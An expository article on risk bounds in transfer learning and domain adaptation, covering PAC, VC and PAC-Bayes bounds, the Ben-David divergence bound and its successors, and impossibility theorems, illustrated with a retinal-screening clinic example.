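# Risk bounds for transferring a learned model to a new task

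## What does it mean to bound the risk of a model on a new task?

Transfer learning reuses a model trained on one task for a new task. It is routine where labels are expensive, as in medical imaging. A risk bound is a theorem that gives an upper limit on a model's error on fresh data, and a risk bound for transfer gives that limit for the new task, where data is limited. Around 1970, Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis developed the theory for the ordinary case, in which training data and future data come from the same distribution. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) traces the first rigorous results for transfer to 2007 work by Ben-David and colleagues, which covered a task that stays the same while the distribution of its data changes. *Risk Bounds for Transferring Representations With and Without Fine-Tuning* (McNamara and Balcan, 2017) studies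 a practice more typical of neural networks, in which part of a network trained on one task is reused for a different one.

### From everyday photographs to the retina

Suppose a clinic has 200 photographs of retinas, and a specialist has labelled each by whether it shows diabetic eye disease that needs prompt referral. Two hundred examples are very few for training a large image classifier from scratch, so the usual approach is to start with a network already trained on roughly one million labelled images from the ImageNet collection to sort everyday photographs into a thousand classes. Recognising everyday objects, which the model learned first, is the source task, and reading retinas, the new task, is the target task.

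*Transfusion* (Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) measured the benefit of this practice on retinal photographs, using the AUC, the chance that a network ranks a random diseased eye above a random healthy one. With 5,000 photographs, starting from ImageNet weights instead of random ones raised the AUC of ResNet-50, a standard network with 23.6 million weights, from 92.2% to 94.6%. With the full set of about 200,000, the gain shrank to 0.3 points. A network about a third of the size gained no more than 0.3 points even with 5,000 photographs. A theory of transfer therefore has to account for gains that range from useful to almost nil.

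The networks here are feedforward networks, which consist of layers of simple units with connections running only from input to output. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the outputs of earlier units, adds a constant and applies a fixed function, most often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which turns negative numbers into zero. Training adjusts the weights. For transfer, it helps to divide the network into two parts. The lower part, the representation h, turns an image into a list of numbers called features. The upper part, the head f, turns the features into an answer. The whole network is the composition f∘h. *On the Theory of Transfer Learning* (Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin, 2020) builds its theory on this split, with one h shared by all tasks and a separate f for each. The ImageNet head has a thousand outputs, none of them for an eye disease, so the clinic's engineer replaces it with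 a new one.

### Risk, and what a guarantee about it promises

A loss function measures how wrong a prediction is. The simplest, the 0–1 loss, is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The risk of a model is its expected loss on fresh data from a task. Under the 0–1 loss, this is the error rate over all the photographs the clinic might take. We can't compute the risk because we don't know the full distribution of photographs, but we can compute the empirical risk, which is the average loss on a sample. A network that gets 14 of the 200 photographs wrong has an empirical risk of 0.07. If the engineer also trained the network on those 200, this figure tends to understate the risk, because the weights were fitted to those images.

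Some error may be unavoidable, for instance when a photograph does not contain enough information to settle the diagnosis. Excess risk is the risk of a model minus the lowest risk attainable on the task. A network with risk 0.12 has an excess risk of 0.07 on a task where the best possible predictor has risk 0.05. Some theorems instead compare the model with the best predictor in the hypothesis class, which is the set of predictors the learner can choose from (all weight settings of one network, say). If the lowest risk in the class is 0.08, the network's excess risk within the class is only 0.04. It is therefore useful to check which of the two excess risks a theorem bounds.

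Most of the theorems take the form known as probably approximately correct, or PAC:

With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, the gap between risk and empirical risk is at most ε.

"Approximately" refers to ε and "probably" to δ. The probability is over the random draw of the sample, not over the next patient. If many clinics each drew their own 200 photographs at random from one population, then with δ = 0.05 the inequality would hold for at least 95% of them in the long run, but no clinic could tell whether it was one of them. The usual theorems also assume that the examples come from the distribution on which the model will be used and that they are independent. Photographs of the same patient's two eyes may not be independent.

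*User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of PAC bound. An empirical bound contains only quantities computable from the data, so it can certify, for example, that the risk is at most 0.12 with probability at least 0.99. An oracle bound compares the learner with the best predictor it could have found. It may contain unknown quantities, but it shows how fast the error can fall as the sample grows. Transfer results include both kinds.

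### Two ways to charge for choice

For a single classifier, fixed before anyone looks at the sample, the gap is small. If the loss lies between 0 and 1 and there are m examples, Hoeffding's inequality gives ε = √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)), which is 0.087 for m = 200 and δ = 0.05. But training uses the sample to pick one classifier out of many, and the more candidates there are, the likelier it is that one of them looks good by luck. For M candidates, adding up their chances of failure turns ln(1/δ) into ln(M/δ). A thousand candidates raise ε to 0.16 and a million to about 0.2. Although ε grows slowly with M, a network with real-valued weights has infinitely many settings, so the formula gives no finite bound and we need another measure of the class's capacity.

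One such measure is the VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. It is the size of the largest set of points that a hypothesis class can label in every possible way. Take straight lines in the plane as classifiers. Three points that do not lie on one line have eight possible yes/no labellings, and some line produces each of them; no four points allow all sixteen. The VC dimension is therefore 3, and for linear classifiers on d features it is d + 1. In the form that Redko and colleagues give, the theorem holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every predictor h in a class of VC dimension V:

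R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( (4/m) · (V · ln(2em/V) + ln(4/δ)) )

Here R is the risk, R̂ is the empirical risk, and e ≈ 2.718. The inequality holds for all members of the class at once, so it also holds for whichever one training selects.

A linear classifier on ten features has VC dimension V = 11. With 200 labels and δ = 0.05, the added square-root term is 1.05. An error rate can never exceed 1, so the bound is true but vacuous, meaning it is no better than the trivial limit. Bringing the added term down to 0.1 would take about 46,000 labels. The bound is much looser for whole networks. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) proves that the largest VC dimension of a ReLU network with W weights and L layers lies between c·WL·log(W/L) and C·WL·log W, where c and C are constants. For a network the size of ResNet-50,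 WL alone exceeds a billion, while the clinic has 200 labels.

PAC-Bayes bounds charge for something else: how far the learner moves from a starting point. Before seeing the sample, one fixes a probability distribution P over predictors, the prior. After seeing it, one chooses a second distribution Q, the posterior, and makes predictions with a predictor drawn at random from Q. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) measures the move. It is zero if Q equals P, and large if Q concentrates on predictors to which P gave little probability. The classical bound, which García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, derive from a slightly sharper inequality of Maurer's, then holds with probability at least 1 − δ for all Q at once:

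R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ)) / (2m) )

R(Q) and R̂(Q) are the averages of risk and empirical risk over predictors drawn from Q. The loss must lie between 0 and 1, the sample must contain at least eight independent examples, and P must not depend on them. The formula also covers the earlier case. If P spreads its probability evenly over M candidates and Q puts all its probability on one of them, the divergence is ln M.

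With 200 labels and δ = 0.05, the added term is 0.13 if Q equals P, 0.26 at a divergence of 20 and 0.52 at a divergence of 100. Beyond a divergence of about 394, the bound is vacuous however well the network fits. Suppose that P and Q each scatter the weights around a centre with normally distributed noise of the same standard deviation σ. The divergence is then the squared distance between the two centres divided by 2σ², so the bound is vacuous if the centres are more than about 28σ apart. The size of the network affects this calculation only through the distance. Transfer can help by supplying the centre for P: weights learned on ImageNet are a legitimate choice because they do not depend on the clinic's 200 labels, though they may not be a good one. Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025), in *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?*, show for a wide range of PAC-Bayes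 bounds that a tight guarantee is possible only if the prior already gives enough probability to predictors that do well.

The theorem covers a randomised predictor, but a clinic would normally deploy one fixed network. Letting the predictors in Q vote, weighted by their probability, partly fixes this. The majority vote errs at most twice as often as the predictors do on average, because it is wrong only when at least half of the weighted vote is wrong.

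### Upper bounds, lower bounds and the test set

All the inequalities above are upper bounds, so a high value is not evidence that a model is bad. In 2017 Dziugaite and Roy obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for deep networks, on the MNIST collection of handwritten digits. According to Alquier, the bounds lay between 0.16 and 0.22 while the actual error was around 0.03. They were a milestone even though they were five to seven times the actual error. A bound of 0.7 is also non-vacuous, but it has no practical use for the clinic's yes/no question, where a coin toss errs half the time.

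A lower bound means that for every learner of some kind, there is a distribution on which the risk, or the number of labels needed, is at least a given amount. That distribution may be artificial, so a lower bound does not mean that the learner fails on retinal images. Similarly, the upper bound of Bartlett and colleagues covers every ReLU network of a given size, while their lower bound relies on a network constructed for the proof. When upper and lower bounds match, the worst case is known, and only further assumptions about the tasks can give a better guarantee.

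A much simpler way to certify a network is to keep some labels for testing. If the engineer trains on 150 photographs and tests on the other 50, Hoeffding's inequality gives a gap of 0.17 for the finished network, whatever the network's size. This is valid, as Picard-Weibel and colleagues point out, and the only sacrifice is some training data. It is hard to beat for certification alone, but it evaluates one network after the fact and does not explain which relation between the two tasks made the transfer work or fail. That explanation is the main thing one can hope for from a transfer bound.

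### Four cases of transfer

In domain adaptation, the task stays the same but the data distribution changes. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (Kouw and Loog, 2018) gives the example of a hospital that installs a new MRI scanner. The diseases are the same, but the images look different, and a system trained on the old scanner's images does worse. The learner has plenty of labelled source data but usually only unlabelled images from the target. The basic theorems assume the model is applied to the target without retraining. They bound its target risk by its source risk plus two terms, the HΔH-divergence (how much the rate of disagreement between two predictors in the class can differ between source and target inputs) and the joint error (the lowest sum of source and target risk that one predictor can reach). The clinic's problem is different because no ImageNet class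 corresponds to a diagnosis.

With a frozen representation, the learner receives a trained source network and a labelled target sample, the 200 photographs, and trains only a new head. Because the class of heads is far smaller than the class of networks, McNamara and Balcan use a VC argument here. If the source features omit what distinguishes a diseased retina, however, more labels cannot recover it.

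Fine-tuning uses the same labelled target sample but lets every weight move, starting from the source values. In practice this often does better. *Pre-trained Models Succeed in Medical Imaging with Representation Similarity Degradation* (2025) found that full fine-tuning outperformed a linear head on frozen features across five medical datasets, and that training from scratch did worse than using the pre-trained models. Fine-tuning is harder to analyse in theory because the hypothesis class is now the entire network. McNamara and Balcan use PAC-Bayes with a prior built from the source representation.

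In meta-learning, the learner trains on many source tasks instead of one large one, say t tasks with n labelled examples each, and then receives a small labelled sample of m examples from a new task. The clinic might already have labelled images for forty other conditions when it encounters a new one. The learner uses the source tasks to learn how to adapt quickly, for example by finding a shared representation or a good starting point for fine-tuning. The theorems often bound the transfer risk, which is the expected risk, after adaptation, on a new task drawn at random from a task environment (the distribution from which all the tasks are assumed to come). Because this is an average over tasks, it can be low even when the target risk on the one disease the clinic cares about is high. Tripuraneni and colleagues use a similar name, "transfer learning risk", for the excess risk on one given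 new task. They assume that the training tasks are diverse enough to cover what the new one requires, rather than that tasks are drawn at random.

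## What can be said about a model used unchanged on new data?

Suppose a large hospital has trained a network to flag retinas that need prompt referral, and a clinic wants to use that network unchanged. The diagnosis is the same, but the clinic has a different camera and different patients, and its many photographs are unlabeled. This is the simplest case of domain adaptation, with the hospital's photographs as source data and the clinic's as target data. Most of the theory builds on a bound that Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues proved in *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010).

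In their model, a domain is a distribution of inputs together with a rule that labels each input yes or no, and the loss is the 0–1 loss. R_S(h) and R_T(h) are the source and target risk of a predictor h (here a whole network, not only its representation). For two predictors h and g, R_S(h, g) is the probability that they give different answers on a source input, and R_T(h, g) is the same probability for a target input. These disagreement rates are useful because we can measure them without labels, by running both predictors on a set of photographs and counting how often their answers differ.

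### Which differences between the inputs matter

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of inputs. Ben-David and colleagues start from a bound that uses twice this distance, but then abandon it. For arbitrary distributions, the distance cannot be estimated accurately from a finite sample, and it counts differences that could never affect the predictors in question.

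An artificial case shows the second problem. Suppose each photograph is reduced to a single brightness value from 0 to 99. The hospital's camera records only even values and the clinic's only odd ones, with all fifty equally likely in each case. The total variation distance is 1, its maximum, because the two cameras never record the same value. But suppose every classifier in the class only compares the brightness with a threshold. Two such classifiers disagree either on a run of consecutive values or on everything outside one. The numbers of even and odd values in any run differ by at most one, so the classifiers' disagreement rates at the hospital and the clinic differ by at most 1/50, or 0.02.

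The HΔH-divergence keeps only differences of this kind. For a hypothesis class H it is

d(S, T) = 2 · max |R_S(h, g) − R_T(h, g)|

where the maximum runs over all pairs h, g in H. The name comes from the regions on which two members of H disagree, which are the symmetric differences (Δ) of the sets that they label "yes". The factor 2 is a convention. It makes the divergence run from 0 to 2 and its half from 0 to 1, and in the brightness example the half-divergence is 0.02. A larger class can only raise it, since there are more pairs to choose from. For the class of all functions, it equals the total variation distance.

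### The bound and its proof

The theorem holds for every predictor h in the class H:

R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

Here λ is the joint error, the minimum of R_S(g) + R_T(g) over all g in H. The proof uses one fact about the 0–1 loss, a triangle inequality. If h is wrong on an input, then either g is wrong there too or h and g disagree, so the risk of h is at most the risk of g plus the rate at which the two disagree. Now let g be the predictor that attains λ.

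1. On the target, R_T(h) ≤ R_T(g) + R_T(h, g).
2. The disagreement rate on the target exceeds the rate on the source by at most the largest gap that any pair can show, so R_T(h, g) ≤ R_S(h, g) + ½ d(S, T).
3. On the source, h and g can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so R_S(h, g) ≤ R_S(h) + R_S(g).

Combining these steps gives R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + R_S(g) + R_T(g), where the last two terms sum to λ. Only step 2 moves from source to target, and it uses no labels, so unlabelled photographs are enough to estimate the divergence.

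Suppose the hospital's network has a source risk of 0.05, the half-divergence is 0.15 and λ is 0.04. The target risk is then at most 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.04 = 0.24, so the network errs on at most 24% of the clinic's patients, nearly five times the rate at the hospital. The true rate may be anywhere below that, including 5%.

*Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2007) gave a cruder first version of the theorem. It assumed one labelling rule for both domains and added the whole divergence instead of half. It also took the maximum over the regions that single members of H label "yes", although the region on which two members disagree need not be one of these. The 2010 version takes the maximum over disagreement regions instead, and it lets the two domains have different labelling rules.

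### Estimating the divergence with a classifier

Computing the maximum over all pairs looks hopeless, but Ben-David and colleagues turn it into an ordinary classification problem. Take m′ unlabelled source photographs and m′ unlabelled target photographs, and mark each with the place it came from. Then look for the classifier that best tells the two groups apart, among those that answer "yes" exactly where some pair from H disagrees. If its error rate is err, and if H contains the opposite of each of its members, the half-divergence between the two samples is

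½ d̂ = 1 − 2·err

The half-divergence is 0 when the best classifier does no better than chance (err = 0.5) and 1 when it is perfect (err = 0). The half-divergence of 0.15 in the example corresponds to an error of 0.425, so the two sets of photographs would have to be almost indistinguishable. If the classifier is right three times out of four, the half-divergence is already 0.5, and the bound can't guarantee better performance than random guessing.

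In their 2007 paper, Ben-David and colleagues tried this on part-of-speech tagging, the task of labelling each word with its grammatical role. The source was financial news from the *Wall Street Journal*, with 100 labelled sentences, and the target was biomedical abstracts. They compared three sets of features: the original 3 million yes/no features, a random projection of these to 200 numbers, and features from structural correspondence learning, a method that looks for features that behave alike in both kinds of text. To estimate the divergence, they trained a linear classifier on 500,000 unlabelled words from each domain.

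| Features | Training loss on source | Estimated divergence (0 to 2) | Error on target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original features | 0.003 | 1.796 | 25.3% |
| Random projection | 0.254 | 0.223 | 56.1% |
| Structural correspondence learning | 0.07 | 0.211 | 21.6% |

The random projection made the two kinds of text hard to tell apart, but it also destroyed information the tagger needed, so low divergence alone did not help. With the original features, the classifier separated the two kinds of text almost perfectly. The half-divergence was 0.90, which makes the bound nearly vacuous, although the tagger tagged three in four words correctly.

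An upper bound on the target risk needs an upper bound on the divergence, but these estimates give a lower one. Finding the best linear classifier is computationally intractable in general, so in practice one trains a classifier with a more convenient loss. Its error is at least the minimum, so the formula can only underestimate the divergence. The linear classifiers in both papers also came from H and not from the larger class of disagreements, which can lower the estimate further. A high estimate is therefore reliable evidence of a large divergence, while a low one may only mean that the training went badly.

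Then there is the cost of working with samples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the theorem holds with d̂ in place of d after adding

4·√((2V·ln(2m′) + ln(2/δ)) / m′)

where V is the VC dimension of H. The 2 in front of V is there because disagreements between members of H form a richer class than H. With 100,000 unlabelled photographs from each place and δ = 0.05, the term is about 0.20 for V = 10 and about 1.98 for V = 1,000, which is vacuous. Only half of the divergence enters the bound, so the same proof would support a 2 in place of the 4. That halves the figures to 0.10 and 0.99, and the larger one is still useless. To bring the term as stated down to 0.1 at V = 1,000, one would need about 60 million photographs from each place. The source risk is cheap by comparison. With 10,000 held-out labelled photographs from the hospital, Hoeffding's inequality fixes it to within about 0.012.

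Ben-David and colleagues tested the theory in 2010 on Amazon reviews. The task was to tell positive reviews from negative ones, with clothing as the target and other products, such as books and DVDs, as sources. With 5,000 to 6,000 unlabelled reviews per product type and linear classifiers of VC dimension 1,601, the bound's finite-sample term is roughly 9, and they openly left it out. They used a classifier-based estimate of the divergence to compare sources and to choose how much weight training should give to source and target labels. More distant product types did lead to higher error on clothing reviews. This is decent evidence that the divergence can rank sources, at least for simple text features and one target, even where the bound is far too loose to give a useful guarantee.

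### The joint error

λ cannot be estimated from unlabelled data, however much is available. Suppose the clinic's photographs follow exactly the same distribution as the hospital's, but the hospital refers patients with moderate or severe disease and the clinic refers only those with severe disease. If 12% of patients have moderate disease, any prediction for them is wrong at one site or the other, so λ is at least 0.12. The network could have zero source risk and zero divergence and still misclassify 12% of the clinic's patients, and this error could not be detected from the unlabelled photographs.

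Estimating λ requires estimating the target risk of g, which takes target labels. Ben-David and colleagues remark that with enough target labels, there would be no need to adapt a source classifier. They reasonably assumed that λ was negligible for the Amazon reviews, because words of praise and complaint mean much the same whatever the product. Whether a similar assumption is safe for retinas depends on how the two places make their diagnoses, which doctors would have to judge.

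The joint error λ also depends on the class. A richer class is more likely to contain a predictor that does well in both domains, which lowers λ, but it raises the divergence and the sampling term. Domain-adversarial training is meant to avoid this trade-off by learning a representation on which a classifier cannot tell source from target. This reduces the divergence but may raise λ unnoticed. If the training maps the clinic's diseased retinas onto the hospital's healthy ones, the features match perfectly, but no classifier built on them can do well in both places. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, likewise states that when the best shared classifier is bad, aligning the inputs cannot make the target error small.

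λ inflates the bound even when there is no shift. If the two domains are identical and the best risk in the class is 0.04, then λ is 0.08 and the bound for the best predictor is 0.12. Feng and Tian (2024), in *Generic Analysis of Domain Adaptation by Divergence Notions*, note that the older total-variation bound doesn't have this defect. It reduces to the ordinary single-task guarantee when the domains are identical, a property that the bound with the finer divergence lacks.

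### What later divergences repaired

The 2010 theorem covers only yes/no classification under the 0–1 loss, and its divergence depends on the worst pair of predictors in the class, even if neither resembles the one in use. Most later work removes one of these restrictions.

Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, building on the 2007 version, replaced the disagreement rate with the expected loss between the outputs of two predictors. Their discrepancy distance, disc(S, T), is the largest difference in this expected loss between source and target. For the 0–1 loss, it equals the half-divergence. It also covers regression, for instance predicting the pressure in an eye. The bound requires a symmetric loss that obeys the triangle inequality, as the absolute error does and the squared error does not. They estimated the distance with Rademacher complexity, which measures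 how well a class can fit random labels on the sample at hand and can give a smaller term than the VC dimension. They also rearranged the proof. If g_S and g_T are the best predictors in the class on source and target, then

R_T(h) ≤ R_T(g_T) + R_S(h, g_S) + disc(S, T) + R_S(g_S, g_T)

If there is no shift and the best risk is 0.04, a learner that finds the best predictor now gets a bound of 0.04 instead of 0.12. But neither bound is always smaller than the other.

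*Bridging Theory and Algorithm for Domain Adaptation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) fixes one member of the pair as h, the classifier in use, instead of taking the worst pair. Its disparity discrepancy is the largest amount by which any g in the class disagrees with h more often on the target than on the source. For example, suppose the classifiers read a severity score between 0 and 1 and flag every eye above some threshold. The hospital's scores are spread evenly. The clinic's are too, except that scores that would have fallen between 0.8 and 0.9 fall between 0.9 and 1 instead. Thresholds of 0.9 and 1 then disagree on 10% of the hospital's eyes and 20% of the clinic's, so the half-divergence is 0.1. A network with its threshold at 0.5 flags all these eyes either way, and its disparity discrepancy is zero.

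The full version, the margin disparity discrepancy, handles k classes and uses the margin loss, which also penalises narrowly correct answers. This is closer to how people train networks, and it made the search for the worst g easier to build into training. One of the sampling terms grows with k²/ρ, where ρ is the required margin and k² is a million for a thousand classes.

Other bounds use the Wasserstein distance, which is the lowest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. If every predictor in the class is K-Lipschitz, meaning that its output changes by at most K per unit of distance between inputs, then the absolute difference between two predictors changes by at most 2K per unit. The proof therefore still works with 2K times the Wasserstein distance in place of the half-divergence. Two cameras that differ slightly in brightness then produce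 image distributions that are close, even if the cameras never record the same value. The bound is weak when K is large, as it may be for a network whose output can change sharply with a small change in the image.

PAC-Bayes bounds avoid the maximum. The survey by Redko and colleagues lists one by Germain and colleagues (2013) whose divergence is a domain disagreement, an average over predictors drawn from the posterior Q. Disagreement is a sensible measure because it accounts for part of the risk. When two predictors drawn from Q disagree on an input, exactly one is wrong, since there are only two possible answers. When they agree, both are right or both are wrong. The average risk of Q is therefore half the disagreement rate plus the probability that both are wrong. Between the hospital and the clinic, the risk changes by half the change in the disagreement rate plus the change in the probability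 that both are wrong. If two draws disagree on 14% of the hospital's photographs and 20% of the clinic's, the change in disagreement adds 0.03 to the risk. Calculating this contribution requires no labels and no search for a worst case.

Wang and Mao (2024), in *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation*, used f-divergences, a family that includes the KL divergence. An earlier framework of this type, by Acuna and colleagues (2021), had an absolute value in its divergence to make the proof go through. Wang and Mao showed that this can exaggerate the shift, and that the algorithm that went with it had dropped the absolute value anyway, so the theory did not describe the method that worked. Their own measure does without it. For a loss between 0 and 1, the KL case reads

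R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + √(2·D(T‖S)) + λ

where D counts only differences that disagreement with h can detect and is never larger than the full KL divergence. A value of 0.01 adds 0.14 to the risk, and a value of 0.5 adds 1. Algorithms built on the new measure beat the older one on three standard benchmarks.

Two papers cover estimation in practice. *ODD* (2025) bounds the target risk of a particular trained classifier using its source risk and a discrepancy for that classifier, and accounts for the region where source and target inputs overlap. *Stein Discrepancy for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) deals with the case of few target inputs and many source inputs. The maximum mean discrepancy, a popular alternative, performs poorly when sample sizes are so unequal. In experiments by Xu and Reinert (2022), a test based on it gave false positives up to 100% of the time with samples of 50 and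 1,000.

The most interesting refinement of 2026 changes what the learner should aim for. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, asks whether the source risk needs to be in the bound at all. He defines the shift multiaccuracy error of h as the largest value, over all g in the class, of

R_T(h, g) − R_S(g)

The shift multiaccuracy error uses only labelled source data and unlabelled target data. If it is small, then h stays close, on the target inputs, to every g that does well on the source. If g is the best joint predictor, then R_T(h) ≤ R_T(g) + R_T(h, g), and R_T(h, g) is at most R_S(g) plus the shift multiaccuracy error, so the target risk is at most that error plus λ. A learner can keep the error down to the disparity discrepancy of h plus a small ε. In the example with 0.05, 0.15 and 0.04, the bound would fall from 0.24 to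 about 0.19, provided that the new predictor has the same discrepancy. This gain is limited because the best source risk in the class is never larger than λ. Stavropoulos also points out that computing discrepancies can be intractable even for simple classes, and he warns against Mansour and colleagues' proposal to reweight the source examples until the discrepancy is small. The reweighting can raise λ by any amount, and the increase cannot be detected without target labels.

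Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, made the label term measurable, but measuring it requires target labels. Some earlier bounds had replaced λ with the average difference between the source and target labelling rules. Chen and Xia show that this average has no definite value if some target inputs never occur in the source, because the source labelling rule is arbitrary there. They instead pair source inputs with nearby target inputs through a smoothed form of the Wasserstein distance and compare the labels within each pair. The bound then needs only a Lipschitz predictor and a Lipschitz loss, and it also covers regression and noisy labels. Its constants can be large: for the cross-entropy loss with predicted probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99, the input-shift term is multiplied by 100 as well as by the predictor's Lipschitz constant.

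All of these bounds keep a term that depends on the target labels:

| Bound | How it measures the shift in inputs | What still needs target labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ben-David and colleagues (2010) | Worst pair of predictors in the class | λ |
| Mansour and colleagues | Worst pair, for more general losses | Risk of the best target predictor, and its disagreement with the best source predictor |
| Zhang and colleagues | Predictor in use against its worst rival | λ under the margin loss |
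| Wasserstein bounds (2017–18) | Distance that probability has to move | λ |
| PAC-Bayes domain disagreement | Average pair drawn from Q | How often both predictors are wrong on the target |
| Wang and Mao | f-divergence restricted to disagreement with h | λ |
| Stavropoulos | Worst excess of target disagreement over source risk | λ |
| Chen and Xia | Smoothed Wasserstein distance | Difference between the labels of paired inputs |

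A better proof will not remove this last column. Stavropoulos notes that λ is unavoidable in the worst case, since two target tasks can have the same inputs but different labels.

### Why the theorem does not fit fine-tuning

The clinic's other option was to fine-tune an ImageNet network on 200 labelled photographs. The theorem does not apply here because it assumes that both tasks share one label set. Its proof compares h with a single predictor g on both source and target, and no ImageNet class is a diagnosis, so R_S(g) + R_T(g) has no meaning. Merging the two label sets, so that one network chooses among 1,002 answers, would give the sum a meaning but make the bound vacuous. The joint error might be small, since retinas are easy to tell from ImageNet objects. But the class of such networks would contain pairs that agree on every everyday photograph and disagree on every retina, so the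 half-divergence would be 1.

Suppose the label sets do match, and the clinic fine-tunes the hospital's network instead. The theorem still applies, because it holds for every member of the class at once. But the bound depends on the network only through its source risk, which fine-tuning on the clinic's photographs does nothing to keep low. If fine-tuning cuts the target risk from 0.20 to 0.10 but raises the source risk from 0.05 to 0.12, and the other terms stay the same, the bound rises from 0.24 to 0.31 even though the network has improved on the clinic's data. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026), on adapting large pre-trained models to a particular robot, uses the theorem only as a "structural analogy", because further training does not change the divergence between two domains. It turns instead to a separate theorem by Ben-David and colleagues for training on a weighted mix of source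 and target labels.

Because the guarantee is uniform, it also ignores how training reached the weights. Two networks with the same source risk get the same bound, even if one is a few small steps from the pre-trained weights and the other was trained from a random start. Fine-tuning, however, relies on starting from good weights and not needing to move far from them. Uniformity requires a sampling term that covers the entire class. If the VC dimension is a billion, which is modest for a network the size of ResNet-50, reducing that term to 0.1 takes on the order of 10¹⁴ unlabelled photographs from each domain.

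Finally, λ is still unknown, even though fine-tuning provides target labels. To estimate it, the clinic would have to find the best joint predictor among all settings of the network's weights, and 200 labels are far too few to identify that predictor. A held-out test set remains the simpler way to certify the finished network, and it requires no estimate of the divergence or λ.

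## When are labelled examples from the new task unavoidable?

The clinic would save a great deal of work if it never had to label a photograph. It has the hospital's labelled photographs and plenty of its own unlabelled ones, and a clever enough method might find a good classifier from those alone. Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, asked what would have to be true for such a method to work. A learner, in their setting, is any procedure that takes a labelled source sample and an unlabelled target sample and returns a classifier. They examined three assumptions:

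1. Covariate shift: an input has the same probability of a "yes" label in both domains, and only the frequencies of the inputs differ.
2. A small HΔH-divergence between source and target inputs.
3. A small joint error λ.

The domain adaptation bound shows that a learner that does well on the source task will also do well on the new task if the two tasks have similar input distributions and some hypothesis in the class has low error on both. Ben-David and colleagues proved that if either condition fails, a learner without labelled examples from the new task can do no better than guessing, even under covariate shift.

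### Two clinics with identical data

The brightness example from the previous section shows why labelled examples from the new task can be unavoidable. Brightness values are even at the hospital and odd at the clinic, and the half-divergence is 0.02. Suppose that every even value belongs to a healthy eye and every odd value to a diseased one. This rule is strange, but it is the same at both sites, so covariate shift holds. A classifier that never flags anyone then has a source risk of 0 and a target risk of 1. The bound still holds because λ is 0.98, and 0 + 0.02 + 0.98 = 1. Redko and colleagues describe a construction of this kind in which a finer grid makes the divergence arbitrarily small.

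A better algorithm would not help. A second clinic could have the same camera and the same photographs, but with every odd value belonging to a healthy eye. The hospital's labelled photographs and the clinic's unlabelled ones would be the same in both cases, so the learner would return any given classifier with the same probability. A classifier's prediction for an odd value is wrong at exactly one clinic, so its two target risks add up to 1 and at least one of them is 0.5 or more. At one of the clinics, the learner therefore has at least a 50% chance of a risk of at least 0.5, however much of this data it receives. One labelled photograph from the clinic would be enough to distinguish the two cases.

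A learner can still fail on the new task when λ is small if the divergence is large. Suppose every eye the hospital has photographed is healthy and has a severity score of 0, every patient at the clinic scores 0.5, and classifiers flag all scores above some threshold. A threshold of 0.3 classifies everyone correctly at both sites if the clinic's patients are all diseased, and a threshold of 0.6 does so if they are all healthy. λ is zero in both cases, but nothing in the data favours one threshold over the other.

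Covariate shift is the usual justification for reweighting, which gives more weight to hospital photographs that resemble the clinic's. Ben David and colleagues found that reweighting can greatly improve the result on one task and ruin it on another, although the learner receives the same data in both. In an example modelled on theirs, brightness at the hospital is spread evenly from 0 to 1. The correct label is "yes" below 0.1, "no" from 0.1 to 0.3 and "yes" above 0.3, and a classifier can only flag photographs brighter than a threshold. The best threshold for the hospital is 0.3, with an error of 0.1. All the clinic's photographs are darker than 0.1, so this classifier flags none of them. A reweighted classifier learns only from hospital photographs in that range, so it flags them all. If the clinic's patients follow the hospital's rule, the reweighted classifier is always right and the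 original always wrong. If the clinic's labels are all "no", the reverse is true. The learner cannot tell which case applies without labels from the clinic.

Learning a representation that hides the difference between the sites does not solve the problem either. Redko and colleagues summarise two papers, by Zhao and colleagues (2019) and Johansson and colleagues (2019). Each gives an example in which a representation brings the two domains together and the source risk is low, yet the classifier does badly on the target. This can happen when the sites have different referral rates. Suppose 10% of the hospital's patients and 30% of the clinic's need a referral. If the features have the same distribution at both sites, any head flags the same share of patients at both. The error rate at each site is at least the gap between the share flagged and the share in need, so the source and target risks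 add up to at least 0.20. A network that is perfect at the hospital would flag only 10% of the clinic's patients and miss at least two thirds of its referrals. Zhao and colleagues also derived a lower bound on the joint error from information theory. Johansson and colleagues attribute part of the failure to representations that are not invertible, since these can merge inputs that need different labels.

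### When unlabelled photographs are enough

The impossibility theorems concern the worst case, and unlabelled target data is sometimes enough. Redko and colleagues report an example with three inputs on a line, −1, 0 and 1, labelled "yes", "no" and "yes". All three are equally common at the hospital. A classifier that splits the line at one point can get −1 and 0 right, or 0 and 1, but never all three. If only one of these pairs occurs at the clinic, a learner without clinic data has to guess which, and a wrong guess gives an error rate of 0.5. A few unlabelled photographs from the clinic are enough to tell which pair occurs there.

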